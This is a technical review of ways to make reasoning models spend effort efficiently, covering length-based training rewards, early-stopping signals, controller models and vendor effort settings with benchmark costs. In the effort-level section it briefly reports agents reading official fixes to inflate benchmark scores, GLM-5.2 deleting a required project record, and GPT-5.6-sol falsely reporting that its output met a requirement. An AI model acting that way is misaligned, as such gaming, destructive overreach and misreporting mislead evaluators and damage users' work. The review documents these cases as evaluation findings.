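*Reward = 1 + 0.2 × (hardness − easiness) × relative length*

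Easiness rises from 0 to 1 as the success rate increases from 75% to 100%. Hardness rises from 0 to 1 as the success rate falls from 25% toward zero. Relative length ranges from 0 to 1, and an answer of average length for its group scores 0.5.

If all 16 answers are right, an answer of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. If only two of the 16 are right, hardness is 0.5 and the order reverses, so the longer answer earns 1.07, the one of average length 1.05, and the shorter one 1.03. CODA subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these differences stay small compared with the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

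CODA neither rewards nor penalizes length on questions with success rates between 25% and 75%, where He and colleagues found that length matters most. The two papers agree that a model can safely write less on easy questions but disagree about rewarding longer work on hard ones. CODA's results suggest that its bonus for hard questions has little effect. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model had the same accuracy with CODA as with plain GRPO (29.6%), and its responses were 1% shorter with CODA. Wu and colleagues also report that performance is not sensitive to the size of the bonus within a reasonable range.

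The proportional savings are largest on easy questions. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, the same model's average length fell from 812 tokens to 203 with no loss of accuracy. But when Wu and colleagues doubled the penalty, the model got fewer problems right during training. They also tried giving the length bonus to wrong answers, and the model wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate.

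Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, measure difficulty before training instead. A reference model answers each question 16 times, and they store its success rate and average length. During training, half the attempts skip the reasoning trace and half include one, so the model gets practice with both. The reward is:

*Reward = (1 + bonus if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.9 × reference success rate*

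A right answer without reasoning gets the full bonus of 0.05. With reasoning, the bonus shrinks as the trace grows:

*Bonus = 0.05 × e^(−0.9 × reference success rate × length ÷ reference length)*

On a question the reference model always solves, a right answer of the reference length gets a bonus of 0.020, and one of half that length gets 0.032. On a question it solves 10% of the time, the corresponding bonuses are 0.046 and 0.048, so halving the length adds almost nothing. All wrong answers to the same question get the same reward, whatever their length.

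With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reason on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and over 70% of the hardest. On AIME 2024, it reasoned on every problem but used 28% fewer tokens than the model it started from, entirely because its traces were shorter. It solved 56% of the AIME problems at least once in three attempts, compared with 46% for the starting model.

But much of that improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general. DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on the same collection of problems, solved 58% of the same AIME problems with 17% fewer tokens than When2Think. On GSM-Plus, an altered version of the grade-school problems, When2Think was about as accurate as DeepScaleR-Preview and used 23% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of When2Think used fewer tokens than its starting model on MATH-500 but more on AIME.

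### Choosing a mode with the first token

In another approach, the model chooses a mode of reasoning before it begins. Several 2025 projects did this, including AdaptThink, Thinkless and ARM. At a larger scale, *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model trained to write a short judgment of whether the question needs reasoning, then turn reasoning on or off. One reward depended on that decision and another mainly on the answer. During reinforcement learning, the share of test questions on which the model reasoned fell from about 90% to 66%, and average output fell from 9,887 to 8,037 tokens. Kuaishou, the Chinese video company that built the model, uses it in an internal coding assistant, but the only published evidence from that use is individual examples.

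OpenAI's GPT-5 also offered ordinary users an Auto mode that chose how much to reason. Raschka considers it "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the interface.

A model trained to choose between reasoning modes often collapses into always choosing the same one. If one mode gets slightly more reward early on, the model picks it more often, which reinforces it further, and the model soon stops trying the others. Kassenaar and colleagues saw this within 30 to 50 training steps when they taught a small model to choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and reasoning for longer didn't make failed attempts succeed. Neither mode solved problems that the other couldn't, so there was no benefit to keeping both. Responses labelled short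 also ended up about as long as those labelled long.

They then switched to competition mathematics, where problems vary more in difficulty, and used three modes. The first token of each response names the mode, and a right answer earns:

- **NoThink:** 1.3 × 0.99984^(number of tokens)
- **Short:** 1.2 × 0.99994^(number of tokens)
- **Long:** 1, at any length

The reward for a correct answer is highest in NoThink mode up to about 800 tokens, in Short mode from there to about 3,000, and in Long mode beyond that. A wrong answer gets 0, and a response that names no mode gets −0.5. An answer that comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short counts as wrong, so the model can't get the reward by naming one of these modes and then reasoning at length.

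Two further measures help prevent collapse. For the first 45 steps, training forces some of the responses into each mode. A balancing term then raises the advantage of right answers in modes that the model uses less than a third of the time, and lowers the advantage of wrong answers in modes that it uses more often than that. After 90 steps, the model chose NoThink for 20% of its responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%, and it chose Long more often on harder problems. Kassenaar and colleagues phased out the balancing term by step 85, but the remaining five steps are too few to show that the model would keep using all three modes without it.

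The trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the starting model on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on prices. At the first section's prices of $0.03 for 2,000 tokens and $1 for a right answer, the trained model is better on MATH-500, where it saves 2.9 cents per question and loses 1.4 cents' worth of accuracy. It is worse on GSM8K, where it saves 2.2 cents per question and loses 5 cents' worth of accuracy.

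A model can save tokens by being equally brief on every problem, so a reduction in tokens doesn't by itself show that it allocates effort well. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore trained separate copies that each always used one mode, and interpolated between their results. On MATH-500, the fixed modes needed 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy as the model that chose its own mode. On AIME, where most problems need long reasoning, choosing had no advantage. Any developer who trains a model to choose its own effort should make this comparison.

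### How much the methods save, and where they might fail

| Study | Parameters | Compared with | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassenaar and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Starting model | 79.6% → 78.2% (MATH-500) | −41% |
| Shim and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Starting model | 46.0% → 56.0% (AIME 2024, three attempts) | −28% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | Plain GRPO | 62.7% → 63.2% (eight benchmarks) | −21% |
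| | 8 billion | Plain GRPO | 65.5% → 65.6% | −16% |
| | 14 billion | Plain GRPO | 70.2% → 70.6% | −15% |
| He and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Plain GRPO | 41.2% → 43.8% (four benchmarks) | −10% |
| | 4 billion | Plain GRPO | 54.8% → 57.4% | −11% |
| | 8 billion | Plain GRPO | 58.6% → 59.6% | −8% |

The savings in the first two rows are larger partly because they are measured against a model that had no further reinforcement learning. The reduction is 8% to 21% compared with plain GRPO, with slightly higher accuracy. The studies use different models, problems and token limits, so the table can't show which method is best.

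CODA, CARE and When2Think all depend on how often the model being trained, or a reference model, gets each question right. That success rate can be misleading. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a question the model can't solve may look nearly solvable. The rate also depends on the token limit during training. A problem that takes 20,000 tokens will look unsolvable if the limit is 6,144, and the model may learn to treat it that way.

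The success rate also changes as the model improves. CODA and CARE recalculate it throughout training, while When2Think relies on stored results from the reference model. In every case, how long the model reasons reflects what it could do during training. If later training makes it more capable, it could still reason at length about problems that have become easy, or give up on problems it could now solve. Developers should therefore retest how it allocates effort after any major update.

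After training, the model no longer has a group of 16 answers to use, so it has to estimate how much reasoning will help from the question and its work so far. None of these training rewards uses a stated confidence, so a gain in efficiency doesn't show that the model got better at monitoring itself. It may only have learned that certain kinds of question usually need long answers. To check, a developer can run the earlier test with small and large token budgets on questions of a single type.

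The four detailed studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematics. There is some evidence that the effects of this training carry over to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained used 40% fewer tokens than it did when trained with plain GRPO, at the same accuracy. But Shim and colleagues leave open-ended reasoning to future work, and there is little evidence on long agent tasks, where a model has to decide how much to think before each of many actions.

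These methods are difficult to apply to open-ended tasks, which have no right answer from which to calculate a success rate. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's effort levels on such tasks with learned reward models and comparisons between pairs of responses. These judges may rate longer answers higher because of their length, which would teach a model to write more whether or not the extra reasoning helped. Developers should test for this bias before training by having the judge score short and long responses that people consider equally good.

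## Stopping or redirecting reasoning while it runs

A developer who can't retrain a model can still stop or redirect its reasoning while it runs. Software reads a signal from the unfinished trace at intervals and compares it with a threshold. The software then lets the model continue, makes it stop and answer, or inserts an instruction into the trace.

The signal may come from the model's activations, its token probabilities or the text of the trace. The software must also be able to interrupt the model and add words to its reasoning. Anyone running an open-weight model can do all of this. Customers of closed models often can't, because many companies return only a summary of the reasoning and don't let users change the reasoning midway. They mostly have to rely on setting effort levels and retrying whole attempts, which later sections cover.

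### Budget forcing

Budget forcing, an early method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025), uses no signal from the model. It sets a minimum and a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. At the maximum, the software makes the model stop and answer, as with Qwen3's token budget. If the model starts to end its reasoning before the minimum, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and appends a word such as "Wait", which encourages the model to recheck its answer or try another approach.

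*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) reports that prolonging the reasoning in this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. That contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. Budget forcing also controls the reasoning without monitoring it, since it applies the same limits whether the model has already solved the problem or barely started.

### Choosing the threshold

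A developer can choose a threshold by saving full traces for a set of graded problems, then working out where each candidate threshold would have stopped each trace and what the model would have answered at that point. Suppose the model averages 4,000 tokens on 1,000 such problems. The invented results below use the first section's prices of $0.03 for 2,000 tokens and $1 for a right answer.

| Stop when confidence reaches | Tokens saved | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net value over 1,000 problems |
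|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.5% | 2 | 2 | +$7.50 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 8 | 3 | +$10.00 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 20 | 5 | +$6.00 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 60 | 10 | −$20.00 |

Stopping gains a right answer when the model would have abandoned that answer if it had kept reasoning. At these prices, 0.95 is the best threshold. If a right answer were worth $10, the net loss of five right answers would cost more than the tokens saved, and 0.98 would be best. The developer should then test the chosen threshold on new problems, because the threshold that scores best in a comparison usually does slightly worse on new problems.

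Losing eight right answers in 1,000 is also compatible with a true loss rate of about 1.4%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) allows for such sampling error with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test, which accepts only stopping rules that keep the share of right answers lost below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, a learned stopping rule for Qwen3 models saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens on mathematics than a fixed token budget did. Neither kind of rule was better on every task, so learned rules should be compared with a fixed budget.

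The guarantee holds only for the kind of task used to set the threshold. When Dong and colleagues applied stopping rules to a different task, the losses exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 task pairs. Setting the threshold again on the new task fixed this.

### A classifier on hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier to judge the answers a model reaches partway through its reasoning. They built it in four steps:

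1. They collected traces on up to 1,000 problems from each dataset and split them wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the intermediate answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. Pieces with no answer joined a neighbouring piece that had one.
3. For each piece, they recorded the hidden state at its last token, which is the list of activations in the model's final layer at that point.
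4. They trained the classifier to turn that hidden state into a probability that the answer was right.

The classifier can be very simple. In many cases a weighted sum of the activations, converted to a probability, worked about as well as a small neural network.

For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 and an expected calibration error of 0.03 on MATH problems. Stopping at the first intermediate answer with a probability above 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens and left accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens, with accuracy at 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers used a similar number of tokens, but accuracy was about 82.5%.

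These savings show that the model often kept working after its activations indicated a right answer, a clear example of monitoring without control. But the thresholds come from a curve plotted from results on the test problems, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand might do slightly worse. A live system would also need a quick way to detect each intermediate answer as it appears, whereas here Gemini found them in finished traces.

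The classifier is much less reliable on unfamiliar material. One trained on MATH worked equally well on grade-school problems, but on AIME its AUROC fell to 0.76 and its calibration error rose to 0.28. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right on MATH, compared with 35% on AIME, so the classifier was probably overconfident on AIME. A threshold of 0.85 would then accept many wrong answers. On logic puzzles, the classifier trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.63, and one trained on grade-school problems had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. A system that handles several subjects therefore needs graded examples from each, and a rule for handling questions that fit none.

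### The probability of a trial answer

Another approach is to make the model answer early and check how sure it is. In DEER, Yang and colleagues' version, whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. It then averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, the confidence is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, that is too low, so the software would delete the trial answer and let the reasoning continue from where it was.

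On four benchmarks, DEER shortened the output of four DeepSeek models by 30% to 43% on average and raised their average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The accuracy gains are doubtful because a low token limit probably cut off many of the traces in the comparison, which would give an advantage to any method that answers sooner. Without DEER, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems in that comparison and averaged 3,787 tokens. In the MetaCtrl paper, Wen and colleagues report 50.0% and 10,570 tokens for the same model on the same contest.

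Mo and colleagues independently tested DEER with longer limits on two models and three mathematics benchmarks. At one threshold, it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. This result supports the savings but suggests that accuracy will stay about level.

The savings also depend on where confidence is checked. When Mo and colleagues allowed a loss of at most one point, checking at natural breaks in the reasoning saved up to 28.3% of tokens, while checking at their own preset positions saved up to 13.9%. Some of the difference arose because the preset checks were more frequent and so used more tokens.

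A wrong trial answer can still have a high probability. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, which led DEER's developers to also require that the model end its reasoning on its own after giving the trial answer. On MATH-500, this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone.

### Why a stable answer is a poor signal

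Some systems check whether the trial answer has stopped changing, rather than how probable it is. If the model gives the same answer three times in a row, it has presumably finished. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 such rules, which differed in how many recent answers they compared, how many had to match, and how often they asked for one. They set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points and required a saving of 30%. None of the rules met any of the standards, while DEER met all three. The smallest accuracy loss among the rules was 2.7 points for a 10% saving and 11.8 points for a 30% saving.

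A model has to write something when the software prompts it for an answer, even if it has barely begun reasoning, so early answers are often placeholders. In one example, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten checks in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256. When Mo and colleagues reworded the prompt at the same point in a trace, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time near the end.

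Requiring more matching answers before stopping helps only because the reasoning runs longer. One rule required 12 matching answers and still saved 32% of the tokens. It stopped 216 traces on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of those, the model would have reached the right answer, and in 16 it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Agreement among separate attempts is better evidence because each attempt starts from scratch, while repeated checks of one trace share its earlier mistakes.

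However, Wen and colleagues cite figures from another paper in which Dynasor, a method based on agreement, cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 24% and slightly raised its accuracy. When Mo and colleagues ran Dynasor at its default settings on Qwen3-8B and one other model, accuracy fell by 56 to 70 points. The paper Wen and colleagues cite may have used different settings, which could explain the gap. Anyone considering agreement as a signal should test it on their own tasks.

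### Token confidence across parallel traces

When a system makes many attempts at one question and takes a vote, it can drop weak attempts early because others will replace them. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, do this with a method called DeepConf. For each token, the software looks at the *k* likeliest candidates:

*Token confidence = −(1/k) × sum of the logarithms of their probabilities*

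This number is high when the alternatives to the top candidate are very unlikely, and it isn't a probability. With *k* = 2, candidates with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. The software averages this number over the latest 2,048 tokens. A trace's score is its lowest such average, so one low-confidence passage lowers the score of the whole trace.

DeepConf sets a new confidence threshold for every question, without an answer key. The model first completes 16 traces. The strict version sets the threshold so that about 10% of them would pass, and the lenient version so that about 90% would. The software then starts more traces, stops any whose average confidence falls below the threshold, and weights the votes of the rest by their confidence. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the vote or after 512 traces.

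On AIME 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% with the strict version and 97.1% with an ordinary vote over 512 traces. The strict version used 84.7% fewer tokens than the vote, but still about 78 times as many as a single attempt, which was right 91.8% of the time. At the first section's token price, the strict version costs about $24 more per question than a single attempt and is six points more accurate, so it is worth using only if a right answer is worth about $400 or more.

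Much of the saving comes from ending the vote early. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the lenient version used 56% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote with no rule for stopping early, but only 3% fewer when Fu and colleagues made it run all 512 traces. For the strict version, the savings were 67% and 30%. A system without access to token probabilities could add such a rule by counting finished answers, and would probably get a large part of the saving.

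Confidence is more useful for discarding traces than for weighting votes. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting votes by average confidence gave 83.0% accuracy, the same as an ordinary vote. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence-based voting methods barely changed the result with 128 traces per question, except when they discarded 90% of the traces.

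Discarding that many traces is risky when the model is confident in a mistake. Keeping only the 10% of traces whose lowest average was highest improved accuracy in 12 of 20 settings and reduced it in eight, by up to 4.7 points. Ranking the traces by their overall average instead lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT, another mathematics contest. Fu and colleagues recommend the lenient version when stability matters most.

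### MetaCtrl, a controller that reads the trace

The methods above reduce the trace to one number and compare it with a threshold. MetaCtrl instead uses a second language model, with 4 billion parameters, to steer the reasoning model. Wen and colleagues trained this second model and left the reasoning model's weights unchanged.

The reasoning model writes its first step alone. After that, the software pauses it whenever a sentence ends a paragraph. The controller sees the problem, the trace so far and its own earlier choices, but no token probabilities or activations. It then picks one of four actions:

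- **Continue** adds nothing.
- **Fast think** adds a sentence telling the model to keep to the essential steps and avoid repetition.
- **Skip think** tells it to solve the problem directly with as little reasoning as possible.
- **Stop think** tells it that the reasoning is sufficient and that it should state its conclusion. The existing reasoning stays in place.

Training used 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each one per update. A wrong attempt scores −1. A right one scores between 1 and 1.5, depending on its length:

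*Reward = 1 + 0.5 × (longest right attempt − this attempt) ÷ (longest right attempt − shortest right attempt)*

If the correct attempts take 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.375 and 1. A variant of GRPO then updates the controller using these scores.

Before training, the controller chose "fast think" in 87% of its decisions on the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it chose "continue" in 77% of its decisions on those problems and "stop think" in 5%. On the easiest problems, it chose "continue" 66% of the time and "stop think" 15% of the time.

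This table compares MetaCtrl with the most accurate competing method in each test. TH2T fine-tunes the reasoning model itself to recognise difficulty and redundancy, while ASAG uses confidence and the model's attention patterns to decide whether to continue. Each figure is an average over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Best competing method | With MetaCtrl |
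|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | TH2T: 54.5%, 33% fewer tokens | 59.0%, 47% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | TH2T: 61.3%, 36% fewer | 62.1%, 46% fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | ASAG: 69.9%, 31% fewer | 70.5%, 50% fewer |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | ASAG: 74.0%, 27% fewer | 74.1%, 54% fewer |

Wen and colleagues trained the controller only with the first model, so the other three rows show that it also works on models it wasn't trained with. On the two Qwen3 models, DEER reached 68.0% and 72.7%, with 32% and 25% fewer tokens. MetaCtrl also transferred to programming, where it cut tokens by 33% to 72% with slightly higher accuracy.

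The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains. On AIME 2024, the first model improved from 50.0% to 56.7% with MetaCtrl, but it scored between 30.7% and 44.0% with four other reward settings. A single run through 30 problems can produce a score of 56.7% but none of those four scores, so the comparison may be between one good run and averages of several. The reasoning models also always chose the most probable next token, which can make them repeat themselves. A controller that interrupts such loops may help less under normal sampling.

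General ability doesn't seem to make a model a good controller. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the same four actions but no training as a controller, lowered the first model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 76.4%, mainly by shortening its work on hard problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best of the five large models tested on that benchmark, at 84.6%, compared with 88.0% for MetaCtrl.

MetaCtrl has little incentive to give up on a hopeless problem, because a wrong attempt receives the same penalty at any length. DEER and the hidden-state classifier stop reasoning only when confidence is high, so a model that never becomes confident continues until it finishes or reaches the token limit. A developer who wants any of these systems to abandon hopeless problems needs a separate rule, such as a limit on tokens generated without progress.

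### When fewer tokens don't save time

Shorter reasoning can make responses much faster. Wen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and the controller on the same graphics processor, and the average time per problem fell from 31.6 to 16.0 seconds on MATH-500 and from 81.3 to 21.7 seconds on GPQA. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and found that response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens.

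However, the checks can use up part of the gain, because each trial answer takes tokens and may interrupt the main trace. Yang and colleagues note that this problem is worst for programming, where a trial answer may be a whole program. They propose generating the trial answer while the reasoning continues, but the first version of their paper gives no measured response times. In tests by Mo and colleagues, frequent checks reduced the token saving by 4 to 7 percentage points.

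DeepConf could delay an answer even though it generates fewer tokens. It has to wait for its first 16 traces to finish before it can set a threshold and stop any others, whereas a server with enough capacity could run all 512 traces of an ordinary vote at once and finish when the longest one did.

A busy server also handles many requests at once. A controller takes up memory that could otherwise hold more requests, and ending one trace early helps other users only if the server can promptly start a waiting request in its place. Wen and colleagues report the time per problem, but not how many requests the server could complete per minute. Developers should measure both under the load they expect, with every check and controller running.

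## Choosing an effort level for a task or a step

Customers who can't interrupt a closed model's reasoning can still set an effort level before they send a request, let the model adjust its reasoning within that level, and try again at a higher level if the answer fails a check.

### What a user can set

Anthropic's current Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. *Effort*, a page in the company's developer documentation, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level affects tool calls as well as reasoning, so an agent makes fewer calls at low effort. The only firm limit is a separate cap on output tokens, which cuts off the response even if the model has not answered.

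At each effort level, Claude decides whether to reason and how much, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model may answer a simple question without reasoning. In an agent task, most of the reasoning tends to come right after the user's message, and the model may skip it when only processing the result of a tool call, even at max effort. A higher level makes the model more likely to reason, and to reason for longer. Users can also influence how much the model reasons with instructions such as "Please think hard before responding."

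Anthropic's adaptive thinking is the commercial version of the self-chosen effort that researchers have trained into small open models. Anthropic describes its behavior but gives no figures on how well the model matches its effort to the benefit of reasoning. It advises developers who steer adaptive thinking by prompt to compare answer quality, token use and response time with and without the added instructions.

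OpenAI and Google have similar settings. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every effort level, and Google's *Gemini thinking* calls the same behaviour "dynamic thinking".

| Company | Levels (most models have only some) | Default | Turning reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High on most models, medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Possible on Haiku 5.5 up to high effort, but not on Opus 5.5 |
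| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Varies; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol | Possible on GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high | Varies; medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash | "Minimal" usually has this effect, where a model offers it |

Google warns that the minimal level doesn't guarantee thinking is off. OpenAI also sells a pro mode, which does more work on each request and is independent of the effort level.

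Effort levels with the same name can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models, partly because developers train them in very different ways. Anthropic says that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and recommends retesting all the levels after switching models.

### What higher effort buys

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels. Four models were closed (GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5) and four had open weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The researchers tested every effort level except max on the closed models, which was too expensive.

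Two of the four benchmarks need only a single response. At each level, the models attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 ten times and each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond four times. The other two benchmarks are for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and Sun and colleagues used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to real software. The models attempted each agent task only once per level, again because of cost.

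The table shows the strongest and the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Accuracy | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6-sol:** AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| **GPT-5.6-luna:** AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
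| GPQA | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 40.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |

Luna improves with almost every step up in effort, while sol reaches most of its accuracy on AIME and GPQA at low effort and has little left to gain. The SWE-Bench Pro rows are much less certain because they cover only 44 tasks. The 95% confidence interval around 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%.

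"Corrected" in the table refers to a version of SWE-Bench Pro, built by Sun and colleagues, that removes the project's history and blocks most of the internet. In the original, an agent can search that history and find the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. Its score rose from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh in the original but was 59.1% at both levels in the corrected version, so most of its apparent gain from effort probably came from looking up answers. At their top effort level, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected version. Anyone comparing effort levels on their own tasks should first make sure that the agent can't find the solutions.

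### Tasks lost at higher effort

Models often solve more tasks overall at higher effort but fail some that they solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium on GPQA, it gained 21 questions and lost five, meaning it solved those five at least once in four attempts at low but never at medium. GPT-5.6-sol had a net loss when it went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, gaining five tasks and losing eight.

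Much or all of this could be chance. If a task has a 50% chance of success at both levels, a single run at each will show a loss 25% of the time and a gain another 25%. About 26 such tasks would produce 13 reversals on average, as many as sol had. If each reversal were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

Sun and colleagues checked their result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, using published runs of five of their models, with four runs per task. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower effort level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Chance can also produce such losses, since a task with a 20% chance of success at both levels would count as lost 24% of the time. In a footnote, Sun and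 colleagues say the losses occur at rates comparable to chance, and they avoid claiming that higher effort makes any given task less likely to succeed.

The benchmark rules may also explain some losses, because they put runs that do more work at a disadvantage. A correct SWE-Bench Pro solution counted as a failure if it cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench tasks had time limits.

Higher effort can also cause failures. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a project's history and removed a record that the task required it to keep, while its lower-effort run passed. Such cases don't establish how often extra work does harm.

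Other evidence on average accuracy is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an agent evaluation project, which found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. In their own tests on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, five models did better at the highest reasoning level than at the lowest, two did worse and one did the same. The models or scaffolds may explain the difference, so neither result can be safely assumed to hold for a new model.

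Evidence on newer models comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by high effort, that gains above this level are uneven, and that max often adds little over xhigh. OpenAI recommends xhigh only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

Such tests need to be fairly large. Suppose two levels give different results on 15% of tasks, and one has a true success rate five percentage points higher. A developer would need about 470 tasks, run once at each level, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

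### Paying more for the same result

The results on cost are firmer. Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the outcome. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Most of the ratios they report for agents are smaller. Between low and xhigh on Terminal-Bench, average cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. On DeepSWE, average cost rose with each increase in effort level for all five models.

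Higher effort makes an agent more expensive partly because it reasons for longer and partly because it makes more calls to the model. Each call includes the history of the task so far, so if every call adds about the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, which would multiply the input by about 3.7. Its input charges rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

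Turning reasoning off can cost more for the same reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Without reasoning, its input charges were 12 times as high and its total cost was 4.6 times as high. Reasoning a little before each action seems to have greatly reduced the number of actions it needed.

Agents use some of the extra calls at high effort to check their work. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label what the agents did at each step. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet itself passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The checks can also miss errors. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement,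 but the grader found that it didn't, while the low-effort run passed.

A user's time can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which raised the cost of sol's xhigh runs on SWE-Bench Pro from $1.24 to $4.62. The higher figure assumes the user does nothing else while the model generates text, so it is too high for someone who starts an agent and goes to a meeting. But it leaves out time spent running tools, which would add to the wait.

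### Letting the model choose from the task description

Instead of using a fixed effort level, a model can choose one after seeing the task. Sun and colleagues gave each model a description of the task and the available levels, and told it to choose the lowest level at which it would still succeed, without starting the task or explaining its choice. Each choice cost only about 0.4 cents, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 had the same 79.5% success rate with its own choices as with random ones, and using its own choices cost 3.1% less.

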